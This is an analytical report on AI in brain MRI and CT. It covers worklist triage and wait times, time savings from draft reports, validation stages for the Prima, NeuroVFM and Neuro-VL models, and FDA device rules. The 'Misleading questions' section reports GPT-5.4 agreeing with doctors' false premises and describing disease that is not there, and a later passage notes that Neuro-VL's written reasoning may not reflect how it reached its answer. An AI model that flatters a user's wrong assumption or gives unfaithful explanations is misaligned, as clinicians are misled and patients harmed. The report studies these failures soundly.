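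Thompson and colleagues give an example in which a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per study, 10% of patients have the disease, and the software has 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. They report that triage saves the average diseased patient about 2 minutes if the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about an hour if the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. An hour seems too high, because the standard formula gives an average wait of only 40 minutes at that workload without the software. By the same formulas, the savings are about 3 and 36 minutes. Either way, triage saves much more time in a busy department than in a quiet one, where it saves only a few minutes.

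An FDA team including Thompson later tested the approach on records from the University of Chicago. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,694 chest CT scans for suspected lung clots from before the hospital installed triage software with 6,558 from afterwards. For patients who had a clot, the average time to a preliminary report fell from 69 to 47 minutes during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell only from 45 to 42 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's estimates of the time saved were 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times.

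Workload explains the difference. A new study of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, and the average reading took about 6 minutes. Three radiologists would therefore have been busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 64% at other times.

The match between model and data is less impressive than it looks. The records did not show how many radiologists were on duty, so the researchers assumed three for the main comparison, although the department usually had three or four. With four, the model predicts almost no time saved during working hours. The researchers also excluded about a third of the scans because the recorded times had the report finished before the scan. Still, the result suggests that a hospital cannot assume it will save as much time as another hospital did, and that an extra radiologist could remove most of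 the need for triage by shortening the wait for everyone.

Both of these studies consider a single triage tool. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models a brain CT queue with two, one for blocked arteries and one for subdural hematomas. In the model, patients with either condition waited less. But patients with a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is also an emergency, waited much longer than without the software because neither tool flags it. The model has not yet been tested against hospital data, though the delay follows directly from moving other patients ahead in the queue.

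### Triage of brain hemorrhage on CT

Hospitals have studied triage for brain hemorrhage on CT more closely than triage for brain MRI. How the software presents its result seems to matter a great deal. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) discusses a study in which O'Neill and colleagues introduced a hemorrhage detector in three stages at a busy academic neuroradiology practice. Neither a pop-up on a side monitor nor a mark beside the study in the worklist shortened waits. Waits changed only once radiologists used the mark to reorder the list. Flagged scans then waited 12.0 minutes on average, compared with 15.5 minutes for unflagged ones.

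This result helps explain why AI triage did not speed up reports in a prominent trial. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,954 head CTs at one center. Reports on patients with a hemorrhage took 147 minutes without AI and 150 minutes with it. The software showed its findings in a pop-up, which had already failed in O'Neill's study, so the trial is good evidence against pop-ups but weaker evidence about software that reorders the worklist.

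A Korean hospital added an AI software's hemorrhage score to the worklist, where radiologists could use it to choose their next case. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology, 2025) compares 541 scans from before the change with 415 from after it. Hemorrhage cases moved from about seventh in the day's reading order to between first and second. Their average time to a final report fell from 24 hours to 14.5 hours, but it fell by a similar proportion for patients without a hemorrhage. Reordering cannot speed up both groups, so something else must have changed too, which makes the shift in reading order the more reliable result.

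Emergency patients often gain little from AI triage because radiologists already read their scans first. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) analyzed 8,723 head CTs and found no significant difference in how long flagged and unflagged emergency scans waited before a radiologist opened them. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans much sooner than unflagged ones, however. O'Neill's team also saw the largest effect in scans that doctors had ordered as routine.

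In an early deployment at the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger, triage software got some hemorrhages read sooner but missed others. According to *Advanced machine learning in action*, the software checked 347 routine head CTs in early 2017 and moved 94 to the urgent list, 60 of which showed a hemorrhage. Radiologists read the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes for routine ones. The software's sensitivity was 70%, so about 26 hemorrhages must have stayed in the routine queue.

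The largest saving comes from a similar situation, in a study by Topff and colleagues that the Chicago team cites. Software checked for lung clots on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons, and the median time to a report for patients with a clot fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. Another study of such unexpected clots found no significant change.

Some benefits also may not show up in report times. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues compared 4,450 head CTs from before and after a hospital introduced AI software to detect brain hemorrhages. According to AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*, the average report took 60 minutes before and 63 after. But radiologists told the treating doctors about a hemorrhage sooner, after 63 minutes instead of 70 overall, and after 78 instead of 96 during working hours. For an emergency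 patient, that conversation may matter more than the final report.

It is less clear whether the saved minutes improve patients' health. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarizes a study by Bark and colleagues, in which AI detection would have saved a median of 13 minutes, and half an hour or more for only 17 of 139 patients. None of those 17 needed emergency surgery or a higher level of care, which suggests that the patients with the longest delays were mostly not the sickest.

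### The randomized trial of stroke alerts

The strongest evidence that AI alerts speed up treatment comes from a trial in the Houston area. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied software that looks for a blocked large artery on CT and alerts the stroke team by phone. Four stroke centers switched it on one at a time, in a largely random order, which helps separate the software's effect from the general improvement in stroke care over time.

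The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure to pull the clot out. Adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the time from hospital arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11 minutes. Before the software, it had typically been about 100 minutes. The alerts did not significantly change how long patients stayed in the hospital or how many could live independently afterwards.

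Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but this drop is hard to attribute to 11 minutes. There were only 57 deaths in total, and the trial was not designed to measure survival, so chance or differences between the patients could explain much of the drop.

The alert went straight to the treating team, so doctors did not have to wait for a finished report. It also came with a phone app that let the whole team view the scan and exchange messages, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of better communication. The app's maker also summarizes Sheth (2023), *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate*, a cluster randomized trial in which similar software did not significantly change the share of patients who had the procedure. The alerts seem to speed up treatment without increasing the share of patients who receive it.

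### Draft reports and reading time

*The Diagnosis a Reporter Leaves Unspoken*, a September 2026 paper about software that drafts brain tumor reports, puts the time to read and dictate a brain MRI at about 11 minutes. It cites an experiment in which AI turned a radiologist's keywords into a draft and cut reporting time for brain tumors by about 28%, with no loss of quality.

*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026) found smaller and less even gains when two neuroradiologists reported on 30 brain tumor cases with and without AI. The typical time saved per case was 40% for one reader but only 12% for the other, and the 12% saving was not statistically significant. The order of the sessions was fixed, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

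Even small changes in reading time would have a large effect on the hypothetical queue of 95 studies a day.

| Reading time per study | Capacity per day | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 95 | 4.2 days |
| 2% longer | 98 | 7.7 hours |
| No change | 100 | 4.6 hours |
| 5% shorter | 105 | 2.1 hours |
| 12% shorter | 114 | 1.1 hours |
| 28% shorter | 139 | 22 minutes |

These are long-run averages for a radiologist who is almost always busy. A real department would call in extra help before the wait reached four days, and it might also respond to faster reading by scheduling more scans or fewer radiologists. Brain MRI in England has grown by more than 6% a year, and at that rate rising demand would offset a 5% cut in reading time in less than a year.

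Studies of other scans also report faster work, but the time saved is not always due to AI. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), eight radiologists and medical students took an average of 88 seconds to report on a chest X-ray in free text. A structured form cut this to 37 seconds, and one that AI had already filled in cut it to 25. The structured form alone therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the saving, and a hospital could introduce one without AI.

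In a prospective study, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists wrote chest X-ray reports in 119 seconds with an AI draft and 147 seconds without one. A senior radiologist still had to review every report. The time saved would shorten patients' waits only if junior radiologists' time was the bottleneck.

Some figures also depend on what radiologists remember or estimate. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which describes a model that drafts CT reports, records a fall in radiologists' average self-reported time from 26 to 13 minutes per scan. Halving the time would make a large difference to a busy department, but a timed test in routine work would be more convincing.

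### Why the gains shrink

Prima suggests diagnoses but doesn't draft reports, so studies of software that only offers a second opinion are more relevant to it. Their results vary widely. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, lists one study in which AI cut reporting time from 170 to 66 seconds, another in which the time barely changed, and a third in which reporting time rose from 4.0 to 4.7 minutes.

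Reading can take longer with AI because someone has to check its suggestions. If Prima raised five false flags per study and the radiologist took 10 seconds to dismiss each one, the extra 50 seconds would cut the radiologist's capacity in the hypothetical queue to about 94.5 studies a day. With 95 arriving each day, the queue would grow without limit. A hospital could avoid this by showing only a few important flags, but then the software would offer less help.

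Radiologists can save checking time by trusting the software, but this risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when the evidence points elsewhere. *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system* (2026) describes a small mammography experiment in which four radiologists worked about 20% faster with AI. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, which could easily be chance. But one radiologist's accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, even though the AI alone was right 90% of the time. With so few readers, this may be noise, but it shows that accurate software does not guarantee better decisions.

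In Savage's hemorrhage study, radiologists' specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3% when they used AI, or about five more false alarms per 1,000 patients without a hemorrhage. Over-reliance on the AI is one possible cause. Being wrongly reassured when the AI misses a finding may be more dangerous. Seyam's team found that their software detected only 69% of subdural hematomas, and they warned of "a false sense of security". In the Korean study, the software made six errors, but none misled the radiologists. Experienced radiologists may find it easier to reject wrong AI results about a common, usually visible finding than about a rare disease.

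The benefit also differs between readers. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports that one of its six readers cut their median time from 9 seconds to 3, while two showed no meaningful change. A hospital with only a few neuroradiologists may therefore save no time, even if readers save time on average.

### What could carry over to Prima

Earlier reading of urgent scans is the benefit most likely to carry over to Prima. Its priority score could be used to reorder a worklist, and the CT studies suggest that this works best when the department is busy and the urgent finding is on a scan ordered as routine. Michigan's long report times suggest that its queue is long enough for reordering to help. An outpatient whose headache is caused by a large tumor could have their scan read hours or days sooner, while an emergency patient might gain only minutes.

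Prima also covers 52 diagnoses, so it would leave out fewer urgent conditions than a single-disease tool. The risk that Mastrianni's team identified would remain for conditions Prima does not score, such as clots in the brain's draining veins.

Lyu and colleagues write that models like Prima could "ease labor shortages". Reordering the reading queue cannot do that, because radiologists still have to read the same number of studies. It also would not lower Michigan's average turnaround time of more than two days, unless studies that are quicker to read went first.

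That exception could tempt a hospital to use Prima to move normal studies ahead of abnormal ones. Suppose 40% of studies are normal and take 9 minutes to read, while the rest take 18 minutes. In the same queue of 95 studies a day, reading the normal ones first would cut the mean wait from 5.0 to 4.1 hours, but patients with abnormal scans would wait an average of 6.5 hours. A hospital that judged Prima by average turnaround alone could report an improvement while its sicker patients waited longer.

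The savings from draft reports are more relevant to Neuro-VL, which writes reports, than to Prima. Prima's suggested diagnoses might speed up some readings and slow others, but nobody has yet published how long radiologists take when they use these suggestions.

Prima could also alert a neurosurgeon or neurologist directly, as the Houston software did. But the 11-minute gain came from CT scans of suspected stroke patients and from an app that connected the whole team.

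## Clinical validation from one hospital's records to routine care

The one-year test at Michigan was the first stage in validating Prima. Before doctors rely on it, researchers would still need to test it on other hospitals' patients, on live cases, alongside radiologists, and finally in a trial that measures patients' health. The same laboratory has taken its newer models, NeuroVFM and Neuro-VL, somewhat further, but most of its results still measure how accurate the models are on their own, not whether doctors do better with them.

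### The certification pathway

Lyu and colleagues present their study as part of a pathway that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed for certifying generalist medical AI, models that perform many tasks. Researchers can test a hemorrhage detector on a large sample of hemorrhages, but a model that scores 52 diagnoses, urgency and 15 types of referral is much harder to test completely, and one that answers any question about a scan is harder still. The pathway is therefore modeled on the training of physicians, who also cannot be tested on every disease.

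The first stage consists of standardized tests and scenario analysis. Lyu and colleagues write that they aimed "to show only that Prima has established a foundation of medical knowledge". After passing the exams, a doctor works under supervision and gradually gains independence. Software would similarly run first where its output cannot affect care, then alongside clinicians who check it, and only then in routine use.

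The comparison with doctors has limits. A junior doctor who sees something unfamiliar can ask a colleague, but Prima scores every scan for the same 52 diagnoses, even when the scan shows a disease that isn't on its list. A flaw in the model would also affect every hospital that installed it, whereas a gap in one doctor's knowledge affects only that doctor's patients.

Even at this first stage, the team's calculation of how many scans it needed does not fit the test it ran. Lyu and colleagues took as their benchmark a model by Gauriau and colleagues, which used the FLAIR sequence to sort brain MRIs into normal and abnormal and reached an AUC of 78%. They then used a formula for a trial that compares two groups of patients:

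patients per group = (2.326 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 / 0.02² = 11,169

The numbers in the first bracket set the accepted risk of a false positive result (1%) and of missing a real difference (10%). The 0.78 is the expected performance of both models, and 0.02 is the margin by which Prima should outperform the other. The two groups total 22,338 patients. But if both models perform equally well, no number of patients can show that one is two points better. The formula is instead correct for testing whether Prima is at most two points worse. It also treats an AUC as the share of patients classified correctly and assumes two groups of patients, while the Michigan test had only one.

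The test was still large enough to judge how well Prima separates normal scans from abnormal ones. However, the benchmark AUC of 78% was undemanding, because earlier software had done better. In *Deep learning models for triaging hospital head MRI examinations* (2022), Wood and colleagues at King's College London reported AUCs above 90% for detecting abnormal scans, using models trained on 70,206 examinations from two British hospital networks. The two AUCs are not strictly comparable, because different hospitals define "abnormal" differently.

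### NeuroVFM on Michigan's records

Kondepudi and colleagues published NeuroVFM in *Nature Medicine* on 10 July 2026. They trained it on 5.24 million volumes (single MRI sequences or CT series) from 566,915 studies, about half of them CT. The training method hides about 85% of a scan, and the model learns to predict an abstract description of the hidden part from the rest. The method needs no radiology reports, so the team could also use more than 120,000 studies that had none.

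The paper includes the fairest published comparison between Prima and a successor. The team froze each model, trained the same type of classifier on top of it, and tested each on the same year of Michigan scans. On this longer list of 74 diagnoses, NeuroVFM's mean AUC for MRI was 92.5% and Prima's was about 88.6%, a difference of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.2).

NeuroVFM beat BiomedCLIP, a model trained on figures from medical articles, by a smaller margin, 2.9 points. In the Prima paper, Prima beat BiomedCLIP by at least two points. The comparison is inexact because the 2.9 points may include results on CT scans, which Prima cannot read, but it suggests that Prima's advantage over older models depends partly on the diagnoses and classifier the researchers chose.

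The team also tested whether NeuroVFM could sort patients by urgency. NeuroVFM, connected to an open-source language model, wrote a list of findings for each of 300 studies. A general-purpose language model then read each list and rated the study as unremarkable, routine or urgent. NeuroVFM's lists led to the right rating 11 percentage points more often than lists from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 20 points more often than lists from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both general models from 2025. When the rating model received the radiologists' findings instead, it was right more than 96% of the time, so most errors came from misreading the images.

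Three details weaken this result. A third of the 300 studies were urgent by design, a far higher share than in routine care, so the test had few chances to produce false alarms. GPT-5 and Claude were also subject to their providers' input limits, which matter for studies with hundreds of images. The three experts who preferred NeuroVFM's reports to GPT-5's by more than two to one were all co-authors of the paper, including Hollon. The models' names were hidden, but outside experts would still have been more convincing.

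### External validation

Researchers might test how well a brain MRI model works with unfamiliar patients, scanners and protocols by running it on a year of consecutive scans from ten community hospitals, without changing anything, including its cut-offs.

The cut-offs matter because they can fail even when the AUC does not change. Suppose a hospital sets a cut-off that gives 90% specificity, and the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve. At a second hospital, a different scanner raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation. The AUC stays the same because the ranking of patients has not changed. But specificity falls to Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 78%, so the share of healthy patients with a false alarm rises from 10% to 22%.

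Wood and colleagues tested their models across the two British networks, and the AUC changed by no more than two points from one to the other. That is a good result, but two large networks in one country may resemble each other more than either resembles a small rural hospital.

Prima's results on public datasets are only a partial external validation because the tests measured sensitivity but not false alarms. Lyu and colleagues also tested Prima on public collections for autism and dementia, but they trained a new classifier on each collection. Those results show that Prima's description of a scan contains useful information about these conditions, but not how well a finished product would work at a new hospital.

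Kondepudi and colleagues tested NeuroVFM more strictly by training a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on one public collection and applying it unchanged to two others. NeuroVFM reached AUCs of 93.5% and 88.1%, compared with 76.2% and 69.1% for HLIP, an earlier model from the same laboratory. However, research collections usually contain selected volunteers and standardized scans, so a mixed hospital worklist could be harder.

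NeuroVFM did less well outside Michigan in tests by a research group with a rival model. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) introduces that model, Neuro-JEPA, which was trained on about 1.55 million brain MRI scans. Neuro-JEPA outperformed NeuroVFM on patients from Massachusetts General Hospital and, by a much larger margin, on patients from its own institution, New York University (NYU). This suggests that models have an advantage on scans from the institution where they were developed, which would also help Prima, NeuroVFM and Neuro-VL in any test on Michigan's scans.

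Outside researchers could run this comparison because the Michigan team released NeuroVFM's parameters. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) also uses them to study artifacts, the distortions that can spoil an MRI scan. Prima's license permits similar research. The most useful independent test would run Prima unchanged on consecutive scans from a hospital that does not refer patients to Ann Arbor, and report both false alarms and missed cases.

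### Neuro-VL on public datasets

Neuro-VL has had the broadest external testing of the three models. Zhao and colleagues collected 961,683 studies from 440,236 Michigan patients, 421,457 of them MRI and 540,226 CT. They trained the model on 911,506 of these and kept most of the rest for testing. Their benchmark combines some of the held-out Michigan scans with 24 public datasets from 21 countries, and contains 31,975 questions with a fixed set of answers and 3,933 report-writing tasks.

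The questions cover where an abnormality is, what it looks like and what disease it most likely represents. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 on 16 of the 17 combinations of task and data source.

| Comparison model | Date | Neuro-VL's average lead | Reports preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 15.9 points | 2.4 to 1 |
| Gemma 4 | July 2026 (technical report) | 16.9 points | 5.0 to 1 |
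| NeuroVFM | July 2026 (publication) | 23.0 points | Not in the main comparison |

GPT-5.4 was eight months old when the Neuro-VL paper appeared, so the lead over the best general models of November 2026 could be smaller.

The 23-point lead over NeuroVFM is probably larger than the actual difference in how well the two models read scans. NeuroVFM lists findings but does not answer questions, so the team had GPT-5.4 answer each question using NeuroVFM's list. If the list left out the relevant detail, the answer was likely to be wrong even when NeuroVFM had read the scan correctly. The same results imply that GPT-5.4 beat NeuroVFM by about seven points, although NeuroVFM had beaten the older GPT-5 at sorting patients by urgency. The models' ranking therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the model version.

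Some of the benchmark is also easier than routine work. When a public dataset included lesion outlines, the team used only scans whose lesion was larger than the dataset's median. This makes the correct answer clearer but excludes the small metastases and early strokes that a radiologist is most likely to miss.

The team used a language model, NeuroJudge, to pick the better reports by comparing them with the radiologist's report. Zhao and colleagues checked its choices against those of three clinical experts on 200 studies. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement between NeuroJudge and the experts was 0.55, and agreement among the experts was 0.64. NeuroJudge is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert when comparing thousands of reports. But the check used reports by GPT-5 and NeuroVFM, so it did not show whether NeuroJudge rates Neuro-VL's style of writing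 fairly.

Neuro-VL can also compare a scan with an earlier one, which Prima cannot. On Michigan patients, it correctly answered 96.9% of questions about how the disease was developing, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5.4. It was less accurate, at 80.3%, on questions about what treatment the patient had received between two scans.

Its measurements are too rough to track a tumor over time. On public scans of gliomas and meningiomas, its estimates of tumor size were off by an average of 7 to 9 millimeters in each direction. If a tumor grew from 30 to 35 millimeters, an error of that size could easily hide the growth or make the tumor seem to shrink.

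### Misleading questions

A model that converses with doctors can make errors that Prima, which gives fixed scores, cannot. If a doctor asks about "the abscess on the left" when there is no abscess, the model might describe one anyway. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal, half brain MRIs and half head CTs. They counted a response as a success if it did not claim any significant disease.

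| Question | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes a disease is present | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes a disease in a particular place | 97.3% | 51.4% |

The team also reused the 246 glioma and stroke scans from its test of misleading patient histories, but this time the doctor's question named either the correct or the wrong diagnosis. When the question named the wrong diagnosis instead of the correct one, Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 95.1% to 90.2%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 99.6% to 44.5%. GPT-5.4 did better than Neuro-VL when the doctor was right, perhaps because it tended to agree with the doctor either way.

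Neuro-VL had been trained for this kind of test. Some of its training questions about one patient's scan were paired with a different patient's images, and the correct response was to point out the mistake. This is a sensible way to make the model safer, but the model may do less well on misleading questions unlike its training examples.

Even a success rate of 96.1% would produce many errors in a busy hospital. If 40% of the scans in Michigan's test year were normal, as in Prima's training set, Neuro-VL would report a significant disease in roughly 460 of about 11,800 normal scans, and a radiologist would have to catch each error.

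Background text can also affect a model's answer even when the text contains no false claim. Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, tested 12 open-weight vision-language models on depression and cognitive decline, conditions that an MRI scan alone cannot reliably diagnose. One small model's score rose by up to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came when the prompt mentioned that an MRI was available, before the model received any image. Replacing the patient's scan with an unrelated picture, sometimes a photograph of a dog, did not consistently lower the models' scores.

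Vu and Balloccu did not test the Michigan models, but Zhao's team found a related problem in early versions of Neuro-VL, which were sensitive to the wording of questions and answer options. The team therefore trained later versions to describe the images before answering. A useful check would be to repeat the benchmark with each patient's scan swapped for someone else's. If the score stayed high, the model would be getting answers from the text.

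### Silent trials

A silent trial tests whether the software handles missing sequences, late images, new scanners and the usual mix of patients. It cannot harm anyone, because the staff do not see the output, and the hospital can count the alerts they would have received.

Kondepudi and colleagues ran a silent trial of NeuroVFM across Michigan's health system from 18 to 25 January 2026. NeuroVFM and GPT-5 each wrote findings for head and neck CT and MRI studies. According to AZoLifeSciences, which put the total at more than 1,100 scans, the NeuroVFM system sorted urgent from non-urgent patients with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the GPT-5 system. NeuroVFM's reports missed critical findings in 21 of the 155 patients who had them.

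The model therefore detected critical findings in 86% of those patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 91%. If accuracy means the share of patients sorted correctly, the model put about 81 of 1,100 patients in the wrong group. Subtracting the 21 missed patients leaves about 60 false alarms, so roughly 69% of the alerts would have been correct. That rate would be much higher than the rough estimates for Prima's individual diagnoses, partly because critical findings of all kinds are more common than any single disease.

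Under the same assumption, GPT-5's result looks very poor. Software that never flagged anyone would have been correct for 945 of the 1,100 patients, or 86%. NeuroVFM's accuracy was almost seven percentage points higher than that, while GPT-5's was 15 points lower.

A week is too short to say much about any single urgent disease. The number of cases needed to estimate sensitivity is

cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

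Estimating an expected sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 138.3, or 139 cases. If 1 in 500 brain MRIs shows a brain abscess, a hospital would need about 69,500 studies to find 139 cases. Michigan did about 29,400 in Prima's test year, so it would need more than two years.

| Margin of error | Cases needed | Time at Michigan if 1 in 100 scans shows the disease | Time at Michigan if 1 in 500 does |
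|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 6 weeks | 7 months |
| ±5 points | 139 | 6 months | 2.4 years |
| ±3 points | 385 | 1.3 years | 6.5 years |

A community hospital that does ten brain MRIs a day would need about 19 years to reach the 5-point margin for the rarer disease. Specificity is much easier to estimate because nearly every patient is free of the disease. At 90% specificity, 1,000 patients without the disease give a margin of about 2 points.

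Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their data or taking known cases from their archives. An archive search could find 139 abscesses quickly, but it might favor obvious ones that radiologists described clearly. A good compromise would be to measure sensitivity on archived cases from many hospitals and count false alarms in a silent trial of a few months.

A silent trial that used only radiologists' reports as the correct answers would share a weakness of Prima's one-year test. The hospital could instead ask a second neuroradiologist to review every scan on which Prima and the report disagreed. By the estimate above, that would have been a manageable number in the January trial, about 81 scans.

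### Reader studies

In a reader study, radiologists usually leave several weeks between reading a scan with the software and reading it without, so that they do not remember the case. Researchers compare their accuracy and speed under the two conditions. For Prima, researchers might ask radiologists at community hospitals to read 200 brain MRIs each, some with Prima's suggested diagnoses and some without.

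Such studies are necessary because the accuracy of a doctor and a model working together does not follow from the accuracy of each alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 900 of 1,000 abnormal scans, and software finds 850, including 85 of the 100 the radiologist misses. In theory, the pair could find 985.

In practice, the radiologist might accept only half of the 85 helpful flags, which would add about 43 scans. The software would also fail to flag 135 of the 900 scans that the radiologist would have found unaided. If the lack of a flag led the radiologist to pass a third of those as normal, 45 would be lost. Together, the radiologist and the software would find 898, slightly fewer than the radiologist alone. This drop would show up in a reader study but not in an AUC.

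Reader studies are still artificial. They usually include a much higher share of scans showing disease than a normal worklist, and the radiologists know that someone is watching. Nobody interrupts them with phone calls, and a mistake cannot hurt a patient. The radiologists may therefore check the software's suggestions more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

*Foundation models for brain imaging* (2026), a systematic review, found that human experts had evaluated only 7 of 143 brain imaging models. Experts have evaluated NeuroVFM, but they compared finished reports and did not use the model to make their own diagnoses. The study now under way with Neuro-VL is closer to a reader study, because Zhao and colleagues say it will evaluate how clinicians and the model work together.

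### Trials that measure patients' health

The final step is a prospective trial in which the software affects care and researchers follow what happens to patients. If Prima reordered the worklist, researchers would need to randomly assign whole hospitals or whole weeks to use it, rather than individual patients. Moving one patient's scan forward delays someone else's, and if the delayed patient were in the comparison group, the software could look better than it is.

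The trial should measure how soon the treating doctor learns of an urgent finding, how soon treatment starts, and whether fewer patients die or become disabled. It should also record harms, such as unnecessary tests after false alarms and longer waits for urgent patients the software missed.

Effects on health are hard to detect because they are likely to be small. Suppose 20% of patients with a critical finding die or become disabled, and faster reading lowers this to 18%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 6,000 such patients in each group. Michigan had 155 in one week, counting both CT and MRI, so enrolling both groups there would take about a year and a half. Randomizing by week or hospital would require even more patients, because patients treated in the same place and time tend to have similar results.

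If the rate fell to 15% instead, about 900 patients per group would be enough, and Michigan could finish in three months. But an effect that large seems unlikely, since radiologists already read most emergency scans quickly. A more realistic plan would use time to treatment as the main outcome and combine data from several hospitals to look for effects on survival.

Zhao and colleagues briefly describe a planned prospective evaluation of Neuro-VL but do not give a sample size, a main outcome or a trial registration number. Registration publicly commits researchers to a main outcome before they see the results. Without it, a team that found no effect on treatment times could report an improvement in something else.

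### Why a successor's results do not validate Prima

The three models have reached different points on this path.

| | Prima | NeuroVFM | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan scans kept for testing | About 29,400 MRIs | Over 29,000 MRIs and 21,000 CTs | 48,625 MRIs and CTs |
| Outside scans | Four public datasets for its own diagnoses | Eight public datasets | 24 public datasets |
| Live scans | No, offline only | One silent week | Planned |
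| Clinicians | No | Experts compared reports | Study under way |

NeuroVFM's later results in the table can't be attributed to Prima. NeuroVFM learned without reports, from twice as many kinds of scan, and its urgency ratings came from a chain that included two language models. Prima shares none of these features. NeuroVFM caught the critical findings of 86% of patients, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many Prima would catch. Even on the same Michigan scans with the same type of classifier, the two models differed by almost four points, and they may also fail on different patients.

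Prima's fairness results also do not apply to Neuro-VL, which would need its own tests for rural patients, older scanners and each type of use.

The successors still look like better candidates for hospitals. They read CT as well as MRI, so they could help with the emergency scans that take up much of radiologists' time. Neuro-VL can also draft a report and compare a scan with an earlier one, both of which radiologists do for many patients. Its test avoided the possible overlap between training and test patients that makes Prima's results harder to interpret.

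Prima's output, however, is easier to validate than a written report. A hospital can choose a cut-off for Prima's hemorrhage score and count the missed bleeds and false alarms. A written report can contain dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong, and two reports can describe the same scan differently and both be correct. Zhao and colleagues also caution that Neuro-VL's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A radiologist who finds the explanation persuasive could trust a wrong diagnosis more than if the model had given only a score.

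Prima, NeuroVFM and Neuro-VL appeared within about nine months, but a trial large enough to detect a small effect on patients' health could take Michigan a year and a half. A hospital or company that kept switching to the newest model would never finish testing one. To complete a trial, it would have to use the same version throughout, then run smaller studies to check whether an update performs at least as well.

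## FDA authorization for software that reads brain MRI

A company would need the FDA's permission to sell Prima to American hospitals, because federal law treats software that analyzes medical images as a medical device. A version that only flagged a few urgent findings would probably be the easiest to authorize. A version that showed radiologists all 52 diagnoses would need much more evidence, and software that writes reports, as Prima's successors do, does not fit any existing class of device. The FDA has not publicly ruled on any of the Michigan models, so how its classes apply to them is a matter of interpretation.

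### Why Prima counts as a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
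- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Prima fails the first condition, which is enough to disqualify it. The FDA lists MRI among the images this condition covers, and one of its examples is close to a description of Prima: software that ranks possible diagnoses according to how an abnormality looks in an image. Prima fails even if it is called a co-pilot and a radiologist makes the final decision. Heat maps might help it meet the fourth condition, but not the first.

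The guidance is not binding, but the first condition is part of the statute. The FDA could choose not to enforce the law against some image-reading software, but it cannot redefine that software as something other than a device. In the January guidance, the agency relaxed its approach to software that recommends a single course of action when only one is clinically appropriate, but not to software that analyzes images.

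### 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval

The FDA (2025) sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the agency. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval. A device belongs in Class III if too little is known to write adequate controls and it either supports life, is very important for preventing harm to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk.

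Most radiology AI is in class II and reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III by default, but its maker can file a De Novo request to have it placed in class I or II. Premarket approval requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate, usually with clinical trials.

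The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days and on a De Novo request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer its questions.

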